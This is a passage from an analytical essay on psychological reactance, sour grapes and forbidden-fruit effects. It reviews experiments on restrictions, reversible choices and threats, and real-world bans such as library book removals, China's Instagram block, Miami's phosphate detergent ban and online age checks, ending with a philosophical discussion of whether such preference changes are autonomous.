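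*Most voters overestimated the emotional impact of 2020 presidential results* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study by Heather Lench and others of 477 students before and after Joe Biden defeated Trump. Trump's supporters were generally less angry than they had predicted, but those with the strongest beliefs about the candidates were angrier than they had predicted. This fits poorly with the idea that people rationalise most when they care most. Perhaps people who care moderately adjust more than those who care very little or very much. The two studies also measured different things, since a voter can be furious about a result and still find it slightly less undesirable than before.

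Republicans reacted differently to the same election. PsyPost's *Cognitive dissonance might help explain why Republicans lost faith* covers a study by Marrissa Grant and colleagues, which found that partisans' views of the election's legitimacy moved further apart as evidence of the outcome accumulated. In the Bush–Gore survey, a worse forecast for Bush had led Republicans to think better of Gore, but in 2020, with the votes nearly counted, many of them doubted the count. Voters who think an election was stolen don't regard its result as final, and *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) proposes that this may determine whether people accept a loss or fight it.

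## When a restriction raises the value of what is lost and when it lowers it

The record experiment suggested that losing an option makes people want it more if they had expected to have a choice, and less if they hadn't. But people can also come to accept losing a choice they had, as San Franciscans did when the ban on plastic water bottles began. Psychologists have therefore looked for other factors that determine whether a restriction makes people want the lost option more or less.

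Their studies are hard to compare because some measured what people thought of the lost option, and others what they thought of the restriction or of the options they had left. Each of these opinions can change without the others changing.

### Whether the loss is final

Laurin and colleagues proposed that whether a restriction raises or lowers the value of what is lost depends on how firm the restriction is. A firm restriction is certain, complete and permanent. A tentative one might exempt some people, need further approval, be hard to enforce or be repealed. They expected people to accept firm restrictions and react against tentative ones.

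*People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, from the Association for Psychological Science, gives Laurin's explanation of why some restrictions strengthen desire and others weaken it. There is no point in fighting a restriction that nobody can change, but when people have a chance of beating it, a stronger desire helps them fight. Laurin applies this to unrequited love, where a refusal that leaves some hope deepens the attachment and a flat refusal lets it fade. Elster distrusted explaining a desire by its usefulness, but that usefulness may still be a good reason to look for the pattern.

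In the first of two studies, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing more. The others also read that the government had decided to lower the limits. Some of them read that the law would definitely take effect, and the rest read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. The students then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

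Compared with the control group, students who read that the law was certain were more favourable to lower limits (p = 0.04), and those who read about the vote were less favourable (p = 0.06). Both shifts came from students who often drove in the city, and were about equally large among them. Students who rarely drove showed no sign of either. This fits the idea that people adjust to a rule or resist it only when it takes something from them. However, each group had only about 25 students. The questions were also about the law, so the study doesn't show whether anyone's desire to drive fast had changed.

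The second study, of 258 US residents, did ask about the lost freedom, which was using a phone while driving. Some people read that a ban was certain, and others that officials had either a small or a reasonable chance of voting it down. A control group read only about the dangers. Everyone then rated how important it was to them to use a phone while driving, and how much it would bother them if they couldn't.

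Half of the participants read about the law as one that would apply in India. Laurin and colleagues wanted to rule out that people were merely drawing conclusions about the law's merits. A reader who learns that a law is certain to pass may suppose that nobody objects to it and that it is therefore good, while news of a vote suggests controversy. American readers could draw the same conclusions about an Indian ban, but it would take nothing away from them as drivers.

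The versions with a ban in India made no reliable difference to people's answers. When the ban was American, people who thought it was certain said that using a phone mattered less to them than the control group did, and people who thought it might fail said that it mattered more. How likely they thought it was to fail made no detectable difference. These results are good evidence against the simplest version of the inference explanation, although Americans might still infer something about American roads from a ban that is certain to take effect there.

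The statistics are weaker than they look. Each comparison with the control group involves two groups, but the article calculates its p-values as if there were four. Corrected figures follow from the published test statistics:

| American ban, compared with the control group | Published p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Certain: using a phone matters less | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Small chance of failing: it matters more | 0.04 | 0.10 |
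| Reasonable chance of failing: it matters more | 0.001 | 0.02 |

Comparisons with people who read the matching Indian version are stronger after the same correction, with p-values of 0.001 for the certain ban and between 0.03 and 0.04 for the other two. The certain ban differs even more clearly from the tentative ones, by about one standard deviation if the groups were roughly equal in size. So the study gives strong evidence that finality matters, and weaker evidence that a firm ban makes people want something less than they would with no ban. But one standard deviation is a very large effect for a sentence about a vote to produce, and small studies often exaggerate effects.

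Direct replications are hard to find. In *Turning Restriction Into Change*, Uhl-Haedicke, Klackl and colleagues (2019) report a related experiment with 109 students in Salzburg. The students read about a new scheme to make their university greener through tasks such as collecting rubbish and cleaning the pond. Taking part was voluntary, compulsory, or compulsory for a six-month trial, after which the university would reconsider. On average, neither kind of compulsion changed how students rated the tasks. But environmentally minded students rated the tasks higher under either kind of compulsion than when they were voluntary, and less environmentally minded students rated them lower.

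If finality determined whether a restriction raises or lowers the value of what is lost, ratings should have differed between the permanent scheme and the trial. But the study doesn't test this closely, because the scheme imposed chores and took nothing away, every student also watched a film about ocean pollution, and neither compulsory version made students feel significantly more restricted than the voluntary one did.

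Some older results also fit the proposal badly. Laurin and colleagues point out that restrictions in reactance experiments are rarely firm, since a student who can't have a record as a gift can still buy it. But the students who had expected a random gift could buy the record too, and they came to like it less. Laurin and colleagues also say that even a slim chance of escape is enough to provoke resistance, but students in the Stanford study objected less to a large fee increase when it was more likely, even though it was never certain. Laurin and colleagues could reply that higher fees cost money without removing a freedom.

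They also concede that some firm restrictions may be too shocking for anyone to accept, such as an announcement that the government will arrange all marriages, and that how final a restriction seems may matter more than how final it is. The second limit makes the proposal hard to test, because a researcher can always explain an unexpected result by saying that people didn't believe the restriction was final. Asking participants how final they thought it was would help, but the article reports no such question.

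Laurin had earlier found that people defend a system more when they are stuck in it. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Who Cannot Escape a System* describes an experiment in which Canadian women read that leaving Canada would become either easier or harder, and then read about gender inequality in the country. Those who expected leaving to become harder were less likely to blame the inequality on a problem with Canada. This result concerns how the women explained the inequality, and they may have wanted to leave as much as ever.

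The same research group also proposed an alternative to finality as the explanation. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people reacted against a policy only when a cue focused them on how it restricted them. Without the cue, or when something else also demanded their attention, they endorsed the policy and played down the freedom they had lost. On this view, people normally accept a restriction because resisting it takes thought. Experiments on forbidden things may find resistance so easily because they tend to draw people's attention to the restriction and then ask about it straight away.

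### Choices that people can take back

If final outcomes are easier to accept, people should be happier with a choice they can't undo. Adam Smith thought that everyone adapts sooner or later to a permanent situation, where there is "no expectation of change". *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) quotes him and describes three studies that tested whether he was right.

Researchers taught a photography course to 64 Harvard students. Each student made prints of two of their own photographs, kept one and gave up the other, supposedly for the project's files in England. Some could swap the prints over the next few days and others could not. About half of the students only predicted how they would feel about the prints, and they thought that being able to swap would make no difference. But among the others, who lived with their choice, those who couldn't swap came to prefer the print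 they had kept more strongly over those few days than those who could. The gap was still there about a week later, when nobody could swap any more, although it was then only marginally significant (p = 0.06).

The result depends on 25 students. Gilbert and Ebert left out six who replied too late and one who swapped her print. Leaving her out probably made the effect look smaller, since she must have been among the least satisfied. A more serious problem is that the students knew before choosing whether they could change their minds. Those facing a final decision may simply have chosen more carefully.

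The next study removed this problem by waiting until people had chosen before telling them whether they could change their minds. Sixty students ranked nine art posters and chose between the two they had ranked third and fourth. They then learned either that the choice was final or that they could exchange the poster within a month. When they ranked the posters again fifteen minutes later, students with a final choice moved theirs up by about 0.7 places, while students who could exchange theirs hardly moved it. This time the comparison involved 29 students, 12 of whom had picked the poster they had just ranked lower. These 12 either didn't much care which poster they got or chose for reasons other than liking, such as already having an El Greco poster at home.

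In the last study, Gilbert and Ebert described the poster experiment to 89 students and asked which version they would rather take part in. Two thirds preferred the version that allowed an exchange, which had left people less satisfied.

Several later studies had similar results. In one, *Decision Reversibility and Satisfaction* (2022), Li, Ye and colleagues had 130 graduate students in Shanghai pick a job candidate from three CVs. Students who could revise their choice became less satisfied with it, though only three of them changed it. Li and colleagues attribute this to regret and to thoughts about what might have been. But they measured such thoughts by asking how much better things would have been with another candidate, which is close to asking whether students were dissatisfied. They also described the revisable choice as preliminary and gave students unlimited time to reconsider,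 so it isn't surprising that these students kept their doubts.

*Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility An Empirical Overview* (2016) describes as unequivocal the evidence that people are less satisfied with reversible decisions. Ang, Liu and Davvetas (2020), in *Reversibility*, found this effect when people chose based on quality, but asked whether it applies to every kind of decision. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset* reports that some of the people most intent on finding the best option preferred final decisions because deciding made them anxious.

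These experiments mostly measure the value of what people keep, so they are about sweet lemons, but they also bear on the option people gave up. According to *Reversible decisions* (2013), a final choice brings to mind the good points of the chosen option and the bad points of the rejected one. The article's subtitle, with its grass that is "also very brown over here", describes the rarest cell of the grid, a fall in the value of what one already has.

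The photograph study supports half of Laurin and colleagues' proposal, since people do seem to accept an outcome more readily when it is final. It doesn't show that a tentative ban makes people crave what is banned, because the students who could still swap their photographs had lingering doubts but hadn't lost any freedom.

### A mild threat and a severe one

Aronson and Carlsmith (1963), in *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, tested whether a severe threat makes people like a forbidden thing less. At the Harvard Preschool, 22 children aged about four each ranked five toys by choosing between them in pairs. The experimenter then put the second-ranked toy on a table, told the child not to play with it and left the room for ten minutes.

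With the mild threat, he said that he would be annoyed if the child played with the toy. With the severe one, he said that he would be very angry, would take all his toys home and never come back, and would think the child was just a baby. Every child faced both threats, about 45 days apart, and no child played with the forbidden toy on either occasion. Several weeks later, 11 of the children went through a third version in which the experimenter made no threat and simply took the toy away with him. These are the numbers of children who ranked the toy higher, the same or lower afterwards:

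| | Higher | Same | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Severe threat | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Toy taken away | 7 | 4 | 0 |

Aronson and Carlsmith explain the results with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when two of their thoughts clash. A child who leaves an attractive toy alone needs a reason for doing so. The severe threat is reason enough, but a child given only the mild threat needs another reason and so decides that the toy is not much fun.

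The severe threat did not itself make the toy more attractive, because the toy rose just as often when the experimenter took it away without a word (bottom row). Aronson and Carlsmith suggest that it rose because the experimenter drew attention to it, or because the children got bored with the other four. Reactance would also explain the rise, because a child who can't play with a toy has lost a freedom whether or not anyone threatens her. But reactance can't easily explain why a mild threat had the opposite effect.

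The control condition is also weak because it always came last, after the children had been through both threats. In the later study by Allen and Allen, preschoolers ranked a toy lower after losing it, whereas the children here ranked it higher. Aronson and Carlsmith also looked for lasting effects by comparing the children's original rankings with those at the start of the next session, 45 days later. Of the 11 children who had faced the mild threat first, five now ranked the toy lower and one ranked it higher. Of those who had faced the severe threat first, two ranked it lower and three ranked it higher. These numbers are too small to support the researchers' hope that mild threats could give children lasting values.

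### Time and repeated failure

Camille Wortman and Jack Brehm proposed in 1975 that people resist first and give up later. They combined reactance with learned helplessness, the idea that people stop trying after repeatedly finding that nothing they do makes a difference. Someone who expects to be in control responds to an early setback with anger and extra effort. After more setbacks, she becomes convinced that she can't control the outcome and gives up.

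In *Reactance and helplessness following exposure to unsolvable problems*, undergraduates tried to solve one unsolvable problem, four, or none. Some tended to blame themselves when things went wrong, and others blamed circumstances. After one unsolvable problem, the self-blamers were more frustrated and hostile than the others and did better on the next task. After four, they felt more incompetent and did worse. The self-blamers' results fit the sequence Wortman and Brehm expected, but the sociologist Peggy Thoits describes the experimental evidence on how people respond to uncontrollable stress as inconsistent.

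Effort is also a poor measure of desire. A fox that has stopped jumping may have decided that the grapes are sour, or it may be tired and still want them as much as before.

Time may matter mainly because it shows people that a loss is final. If so, Wortman and Brehm's proposal differs from that of Laurin and colleagues only when people learn at once that a loss is permanent. Wortman and Brehm would expect them to resist for a while before believing it, whereas Laurin and colleagues would expect them to start adjusting immediately. Uhl-Haedicke and colleagues mention that smoking bans in Switzerland gained acceptance over time in areas with strict rules and were less popular in areas with looser ones. Both proposals fit this pattern, but so does the simpler explanation that places adopted strict rules because more people there wanted them.

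Difficulty could produce the same change of direction. Brehm, Wright and colleagues, in *Perceived difficulty, energization, and the magnitude of goal valence*, argue that a goal is most attractive when it is hard but possible to reach, because people then summon the most energy for it. An easy goal needs little energy, and an impossible one isn't worth any. A forbidden thing should therefore be most attractive when getting round the ban is hard but possible. *New Directions in Reactance Research*, a 2015 editorial, reports a call for more studies of this question. In the phone study, people's answers didn't differ between a version that gave the ban a small chance of failing and one that gave it a reasonable chance. This is only a rough test, because participants could do nothing about the vote and so neither version called for any effort.

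### Failing at something

People also lose options through their own failures. *Greener grass or sour grapes?* (Pedersen, 2020) summarises six experiments on this that Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent ran with 1,304 people in Norway and the United States. In most of them, participants took a practice round of a cognitive test and then received invented results. Half were told that they were in the bottom 20 per cent and half that they were in the top 20 per cent, according to Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?* Participants then predicted how happy they would be if they reached the top 10 per cent on the real test.

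People with bad practice results predicted less happiness than people with good ones, and said the test had little to do with who they were or with their future success. When everyone then received a top score, both groups were equally happy. Two of the replications were preregistered, and the result appeared in both countries, so this is much better evidence than most experiments on finality or threats. The main exception was people with a strong drive to achieve, who correctly predicted that a big improvement would please them.

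Giving people the top score is like letting the fox taste the grapes. If failure had changed what they cared about, success should have pleased them less. It pleased them as much as it pleased everyone else, so failure seems to have distorted their forecast without changing their tastes. However, a top score is a bigger surprise to someone who has just come near the bottom, and pleasant surprises are enjoyable. That added pleasure might have hidden a real loss of interest.

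Nobody forbade these people anything, so they had no one to defy. But unlike a driver facing a new speed limit, they had a reason to protect their opinion of themselves, and admitting that success would be wonderful makes failing worse. That may be why failure led so consistently to sour grapes. It also explains why they erred in the opposite direction from the voters and job applicants in *Immune Neglect*, who exaggerated how bad they would feel after a setback.

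### Where the predictions conflict

The proposals are stated below as predictions about the lost option. Two of them require some extrapolation, since Gilbert and Ebert mainly studied the option people kept, and Wortman and Brehm were mainly interested in effort.

| Deciding factor | People want the lost option more if | They want it less if |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choice | They expected to choose | They expected no say |
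| Finality | The restriction might fail | The restriction is firm |
| Attention | They concentrate on the restriction | Their minds are elsewhere |
| Reversibility | They can still change their choice | Their choice is final |
| Severity of threat | No prediction | A mild threat was enough to stop them |
| Time | The loss is recent | They have tried repeatedly and failed |
| Difficulty | Getting it back is hard but possible | Getting it back is easy or impossible |
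| Failure | No prediction | They failed to get it themselves |

Explanations based on finality and on severity conflict in the forbidden toy experiment. The mild prohibition was very tentative, since it lasted ten minutes, nobody appeared to be enforcing it, and the child could have picked up the toy at any moment. Laurin and colleagues' reasoning implies that the children should have wanted the toy more. Yet eight of the 12 who changed their minds liked it less, even though children tended to like it more when the experimenter removed it.

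The most likely reason is that the children had already obeyed. Laurin's participants read about a future law and gave their opinion before they had to obey it, so they had no behaviour of their own to justify. Suppose a city plans to lower its speed limit, with a trivial fine and no cameras. A driver who reads about the plan may resent it and value speed more. If she then keeps to the limit for a month, with little fear of the fine, she may conclude that she never much liked driving fast. On this account both predictions are right, one before people comply with a restriction and the other after.

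Researchers also disagree about temporary losses. Laurin and colleagues count a restriction of limited duration as tentative, so it should provoke resistance. But Brehm argued in 1989 that people are unlikely to show reactance if they know that a loss is temporary and exceptional, according to *Don't touch that dial*, an article about smart thermostats. If a swimming pool closes for a week of repairs, Brehm's view implies that the regulars will mostly put up with it, while Laurin and colleagues' view implies that they will long for a swim.

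Brehm's prediction seems more plausible here, and it fits Laurin's own explanation better. She argued that a stronger desire is useful when someone has a chance of beating a restriction. The swimmers have no such chance, because the pool will stay shut until the repairs are finished, however much they complain. A restriction that will end by itself gives people no reason to fight it. Both experiments by Laurin and colleagues used laws that officials might vote down, so they didn't test temporary restrictions.

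## Bans and censorship outside the laboratory

People often predict that a ban will make the banned thing more popular. Researchers who study real bans can rarely ask people how much they want something, so they count loans, downloads or new accounts instead. Those numbers can rise without any change in people's tastes, and they can fall even when people want the thing more, because a ban makes it harder to get.

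A rise in use has at least four possible explanations. The first is publicity. When the singer Barbra Streisand tried to limit how many people saw a picture of her house, the attention led many more people to look at it, which writers on censorship now call the Streisand effect. The second is habit, since people who already use something will look for a way to keep using it. Third, people may meet their ordinary demand through other suppliers. The economists Miron and Zwiebel estimated that American drinking during Prohibition was roughly 60 to 70 per cent of its earlier level, so illegal sellers did good business even though total drinking fell. The fourth is forbidden fruit proper, the only one of these explanations that involves a counteradaptive preference.

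| Explanation | Who would use the thing more | What else one would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | People who had not heard of it | Obscure things gain most, even where no ban applies |
| Habit | Nobody, but regular users persist | The heaviest users try hardest to get round the ban |
| Another route | Nobody, but people change supplier | Use rises in one place and falls in another |
| Forbidden fruit | People who know it well and can't have it | The rise is largest where the ban applies, and fades when it ends |

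### Books that few people had heard of

American school districts and public libraries have removed many more books since 2021 than before, often because of their treatment of race, sexuality or gender. Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Book Bans in American Libraries*, studied library loans in 38 states from January 2021 to June 2022. They compared banned books with 349 books on other subjects that people had borrowed about as often. After the first ban, loans of the 25 most frequently banned titles rose by about 12 per cent relative to the comparison books. They found no effect for the other 443 banned books.

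Most bans did not make a book more popular, and publicity explains much of the rise for the rest. In states with no bans, loans of the 25 titles rose by 11 per cent. Loans rose by about a quarter for books by less experienced authors but did not rise for books by established authors. If readers had wanted the books because they were banned, loans of established authors' books should have risen at least as much, but those authors had less to gain from publicity. The increase was also limited to books that got a lot of attention on Twitter, but this is weaker evidence for the publicity explanation, because people also have to hear about a ban before they can react against it.

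Children in Seattle borrowed the banned books about a fifth more often after bans began elsewhere in the country. The increase came mainly from children who had not recently borrowed anything about race or gender identity. These children had not lost access to the books, and they seem to have discovered a kind of book that was new to them. They may have been reacting on behalf of children in other states, like the women who reacted after watching an actor being shut out of a discussion, but publicity is a simpler explanation.

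Some of the rise may also come from people who already wanted to read the book and had to borrow it elsewhere. In nine cases out of ten, a school library was the first to ban the book, and the figures come from a company that supplies public and academic libraries. A pupil who couldn't find the book at school and borrowed it from a public library would therefore add a loan to the figures, even if fewer pupils read the book overall. This could help explain why the effect was larger, at about a third, when Ananthakrishnan and colleagues counted each state's ban as a separate event. Other people may have borrowed a book to protest the ban, without much wanting to read it.

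The company combined the loans for each state, so the figures don't show what happened at the libraries that banned the books. The study therefore provides the least evidence about those libraries' readers, who are the most likely to want a book because they can't have it.

### A lost habit and one that never formed

On 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram on the mainland. People there could reach it only through a virtual private network (VPN), a service that sends their traffic through another country. The political scientists Will Hobbs and Margaret Roberts counted the people posting from mainland China each day. After the block, the number in their sample fell from about 6,400 to 3,400.

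China's block on Instagram reduced its use, but about half of its users there worked around the block to keep using the app. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that between 8 and 16 million people got round the block. Those who kept using Instagram had previously received more likes and comments than those who stopped, which suggests that they continued out of habit.

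A VPN also gives access to everything else the government blocks. On the day of the Instagram block, new Twitter accounts from the mainland rose to at least six times their usual number. Twitter had been blocked since 2009 and only the number of people with a VPN had changed, so the rise does not show that Chinese people wanted Twitter because it was forbidden. Most of the accounts the newcomers followed belonged to entertainers and athletes. They were not mainly following the protests, since Twitter use did not jump in Hong Kong itself.

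Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. People learned to get round censorship to reach their photographs and then came across political content. Within a day or two, the newcomers mentioned Hong Kong politics about as often as established users did. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also rose sharply, including views of pages about the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square. One popular page listed the websites that China blocks. Its popularity may be a small sign of the forbidden fruit effect, although the list is also useful to someone who has just installed a VPN.

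In the opposite case, people have lived with a restriction for so long that they never acquired the habit of using what it blocks. In late 2015, Chen and Yang began an experiment with university students in Beijing, reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019). They excluded students who were already getting round the censorship and gave a random two thirds of the other 1,476 a free, fast VPN for 18 months. If the ban had made foreign news a forbidden fruit, the students given a VPN should have rushed to read it.

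Only 55 per cent of the students who got the VPN without further encouragement activated it, while 86 per cent of those who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Of the students who actively used the VPN, fewer than 5 per cent regularly read foreign news. Fear doesn't seem to have been the main reason, since the students knew that the VPN logged their browsing, yet Chen and Yang report that about 77 per cent of the men and 62 per cent of the women used it for pornography at least once.

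Another group also received encouragement for four months. Newsletters about foreign news sites made little difference. Four quizzes then paid students $2.50 for a correct answer, which they could find on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Those who had activated the VPN went from reading almost nothing there to reading for 5.6 minutes a week, and the group as a whole kept up much of its reading for the year after the payments stopped. By the end, students in this group were willing to pay about a third more for uncensored access than before. Yang told the American Economic Association that opponents of censorship have to think about demand as well as supply and "tell people where to look."

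| | Instagram, 2014 | Foreign news, 2015–17 |
|---|---|---|
| What the restriction had done | Ended a habit overnight | Kept a habit from forming |
| Cost of getting round it | Finding, installing and perhaps paying for a VPN | A minute to set up a free VPN |
| Response | About half of users carried on | Few students read any foreign news |
| What changed people's behaviour | Losing access | Small payments to try it |

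The contrast suggests that people fight much harder to keep something than to get something they have never had. But the comparison is weak evidence, because Instagram and a newspaper differ in many other ways. A person's friends may all be on Instagram, and she may have no good substitute, while Chinese readers can get some news from Chinese newspapers. The quizzes are better evidence, because Chen and Yang randomly chose which students to encourage to read the same newspaper.

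Reactance theory predicts the same contrast. Instagram's users lost a freedom they had been using every day, whereas the students may never have thought of reading foreign news as a freedom. Hobbs and Roberts measured only what people did, so they can't rule out that some users wanted Instagram more after the block. But habit explains why the most active users stayed, even if nobody's desire grew.

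The quizzes may have worked partly by changing what students believed about foreign news. At the start, students who did not use a VPN tended to think that foreign reports would add little to what they could read in the Chinese press. Those encouraged to read the *New York Times* later rated foreign reports more highly. They seem to have had a low opinion of something they didn't know, and to have revised it once they tried it. Chen and Yang can't rule out that reading the newspaper also became a habit.

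One incident in Beijing looks like forbidden fruit. According to the Open Technology Fund, China blocked *The Economist* from 2 April 2016, apparently because of a cover article about President Xi Jinping's growing power. Chen and Yang mention that some of their students noticed the block and then spent significantly more time on the magazine. These students had a VPN and could still read it as easily as before.

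But the block also gave them information. In an interview with Stanford CIS, an internet research centre, Roberts says that visible censorship signals that the government has something to hide. Like the reader of a banned book, a student might infer that the article about Xi was worth reading, even if her taste in magazines had not changed.

Governments can avoid much of this by acting slowly. China made Google unreliable for several years before blocking it completely, and Hobbs and Roberts suggest that this may have weaned people off it without giving them a sudden reason to get a VPN. If so, how a government introduces a restriction can matter as much as how strict it ends up being.

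### Miami's detergents

The ban on phosphate detergents in the Miami area, which took effect on 1 January 1972, is one of the few real bans where a researcher asked the people affected what they thought of the banned product. *Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory* (Mazis, 1975) reports interviews held seven to nine weeks later with 76 women in Miami and 45 in Tampa, where phosphate detergents were still legal. The women rated the phosphate detergent they had used most over the previous six months on seven qualities, such as whiteness and stain removal, from 1 (poor) to 11 (absolutely perfect).

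On average, women in Miami rated all seven qualities higher than women in Tampa did, with overall averages of about 8.6 and 8.0, as forbidden fruit would imply. But nobody had asked either group for ratings before the ban. The women in Miami had also been using phosphate-free detergent for some weeks, and if it cleaned less well, the old detergent would have seemed better by comparison.

Mazis had a second comparison that avoids some of these problems. One manufacturer quickly produced phosphate-free versions of its brands, so its customers could go on buying the same name. Customers of slower manufacturers had to change brands, and so lost more of their freedom to choose. The average ratings over the seven qualities were:

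| Women in Miami | Old detergent, with phosphates | New detergent, without phosphates |
|---|---|---|
| Kept their brand (23) | 8.7 | 7.9 |
| Had to change brand (44) | 8.6 | 7.0 |

Both groups thought equally well of the old detergent, so losing more freedom did not make it more attractive. The women who had to change brands thought less of the new one. Nearly a third of them also said they needed more detergent for each wash, compared with one woman among those who had kept their brand. This lower opinion of the available option belongs in the "grass is greener" cell of the grid. Experiments on forbidden things rarely measure it, because researchers usually ask only about the missing item.

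Mazis suggests that the old detergent's ratings were already too high to rise much. That is possible, though 8.6 is 2.4 points below 11. Mazis also found no significant difference in how women rated the various phosphate-free brands, and concluded that the ratings reflected reactance rather than the quality of the detergents. A simpler explanation for the new detergent's lower ratings is that people trust familiar names. Women may have rated it lower because they distrusted an unfamiliar brand, even if they didn't resent the law.

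Some households smuggled phosphate detergent in from neighbouring counties or had hoarded it before the ban. Mazis made no predictions about their opinions, because they might have especially liked phosphates already. Their behaviour would then reflect ordinary demand rather than a reaction to the ban. In the economists' model of reactance, a shopper starts buying phosphates only after the ban. His interviews provide no evidence of such shoppers, because every woman he included had mainly used phosphate detergents before it.

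Women in Miami were also less inclined than women in Tampa to support legal restrictions on phosphates. In San Francisco, by contrast, people viewed the ban on plastic bottles more favorably as soon as it began. Perhaps detergent mattered more to people than bottled water. But Mazis compared Miami and Tampa at only one point in time, and the two cities may have differed politically all along.

### Parents who disapprove

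Parents can't usually forbid an adult child's relationship, but they can make it difficult. In 1972, Driscoll, Davis and Lipetz reported that when parents interfered more over about six months, couples' love tended to grow. They called this the Romeo and Juliet effect. Publicity can't explain it, since the couples already knew each other. But causation might run the other way, because parents may start interfering when they see a relationship becoming serious.

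Later researchers mostly found the opposite, but they had used different questions. *Revisiting the Romeo and Juliet Effect* (Sinclair, Hood and Wright, 2014) therefore returned to the original questions, surveying 396 people online twice, three to four months apart. People whose parents or partner's parents interfered more reported less love and commitment, and an increase in interference was not associated with an increase in love. Among dating couples, an increase in interference was associated with less trust and more criticism, as in 1972.

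Sinclair and colleagues also combined 22 studies and found that people whose families and friends approved of their relationship reported more love and commitment. The differences were moderate, at 0.49 and 0.62 of a standard deviation. This doesn't prove that disapproval damages love, because parents may object to a partner who is a bad choice. Their own survey was also shorter than the original and questioned individuals instead of couples. Even so, the findings are strong evidence that opposition doesn't generally make people more in love.

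There may still be exceptions. UC Davis' *Parents and Friends Have Opposite Effects on Young Lovers* reports that the sociologist Diane Felmlee expects students to love a partner more if their parents strongly disapprove. But according to Sinclair and colleagues, Felmlee's study found that parental disapproval made a break-up less likely only when friends approved. The friends' support might have kept those couples together despite the parents.

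The result fits poorly with the idea that tentative restrictions increase desire. Parental opposition is a very tentative restriction, since couples can ignore it and parents may change their minds, yet it did not make people love their partners more. This is possibly because most parents who interfere do so by criticising the partner, which gives their child reasons to doubt the partner as well as something to resist.

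### Age checks online

Since July 2025, the United Kingdom has required websites with pornography to check that their visitors are adults. In December 2025, Australia began requiring the largest social media companies to keep children under 16 from having accounts. In experiments, age labels made invented video games more appealing to children who were too young for them, so these laws might backfire.

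VPN apps rose to the top of the British download charts within days of the new checks. As in China, such figures don't show that anyone wanted the websites more. An adult who has visited a site for years may get a VPN to avoid showing it his passport, even though he wants to visit the site no more than before. Downloads also don't reveal the user's age, so they can't show how children responded. A better measure would be total visits by children, including those through a VPN, but VPNs are designed to make that hard to count.

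Australia's law affects children in both of the situations seen in the Chinese cases. A fifteen-year-old who loses an account is like a Chinese Instagram user in 2014, with friends and habits to return to, while a nine-year-old who has never had one is more like the students in Beijing. If the Chinese results carry over, most of the evasion should come from older children and should decline as younger ones grow up without accounts. But the results may not carry over well, because a nine-year-old in Australia can see older children and adults using social media every day, while few of the Beijing students had friends who read the *New York Times*.

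The age limit also allows a fairly direct test for the forbidden fruit effect. Researchers could compare children a month short of their sixteenth birthday with children a month past it. The two groups should be alike in nearly every other way and will have heard the same news about the law. If the younger children say they want an account more, and the difference disappears once they turn 16, publicity can't explain it. Researchers would also have to ask who had an account before, because a child who misses an old one may want it back out of habit.

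## Are these changes of preference equally non-autonomous?

Suppose a study found that Australian fifteen-year-olds want a social media account more because the law denies them one. Parents and lawmakers would still have to decide how much weight to give that desire. It seems to deserve little if it is only a by-product of the ban, but if it is the children's own, it deserves as much as their other desires.

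Elster's work doesn't settle this question. He was sure that sour grapes are not autonomous, but his 1983 book treated autonomy as "a mere residual", the desires left after setting aside those that certain suspect processes produce. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that this is circular, because we have to know what autonomy is before we can say which processes are suspect. Other philosophers and psychologists have proposed tests that don't rely on a list of suspect processes. Most of them wrote about sour grapes or defiance, but their tests can be applied to all three kinds of preference change.

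### Causes that have to stay hidden

Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. To decide for herself, a person must be disposed to judge, if she thought about it, that what she pursues is worth pursuing, though she need never actually think about it. A gifted pianist who goes into cancer research without weighing the two careers meets this condition if she could explain her choice when asked. Her reflection must also be independent, meaning that nothing interferes with it in a way that stops the decision from being hers.

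Colburn calls one kind of interference covert influence. An influence is covert if it can explain a preference only while the person doesn't know about it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. In the interval, people want ice cream and suppose they want it for its taste. If a woman in the audience learns about the pictures, she may find that she has other reasons to want ice cream, which then explain her preference. Or she may reject the desire but still feel it as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the pictures no longer explain a preference she sincerely holds.

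Many harmless wants, such as the wish to sleep at the end of the day, have causes that people never think about. Colburn doesn't object to these, because people who learn what makes them sleepy still want to sleep. Aesop's fox, by contrast, comes to believe that the grapes are sour because it can't reach them. It could not accept this explanation and keep the belief, since the height of a vine is no evidence of how its grapes taste.

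Colburn holds that adaptive preferences always have covert causes, which seems too strong. A man who hoped to play professional football might find at eighteen that he isn't good enough, and later stop caring. He can acknowledge that this is why he stopped caring without regaining the ambition. So sour grapes fail the test when they rest on a false belief about the lost option, but may pass it when the person has simply lost interest.

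Colburn doesn't apply his test to forbidden fruit, but a preference for what is forbidden does surprisingly well on it. A reader who wants a dull book because an official banned it can know this and still want it. Ovid knew this about himself, since he wrote that "we" strive for what is forbidden. The reader can also accept the cause of her want as a reason for it, which the fox and the cinema audience can't do. Many people think that an unjust ban is a reason to read a book, but nobody thinks that a flashed picture is a reason to eat ice cream.

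Passing this test doesn't make her preference autonomous. Colburn claims that independence requires the absence of covert influence, but leaves open whether it requires anything more. A smoker, for example, may know exactly why she craves a cigarette and still wish that she didn't.

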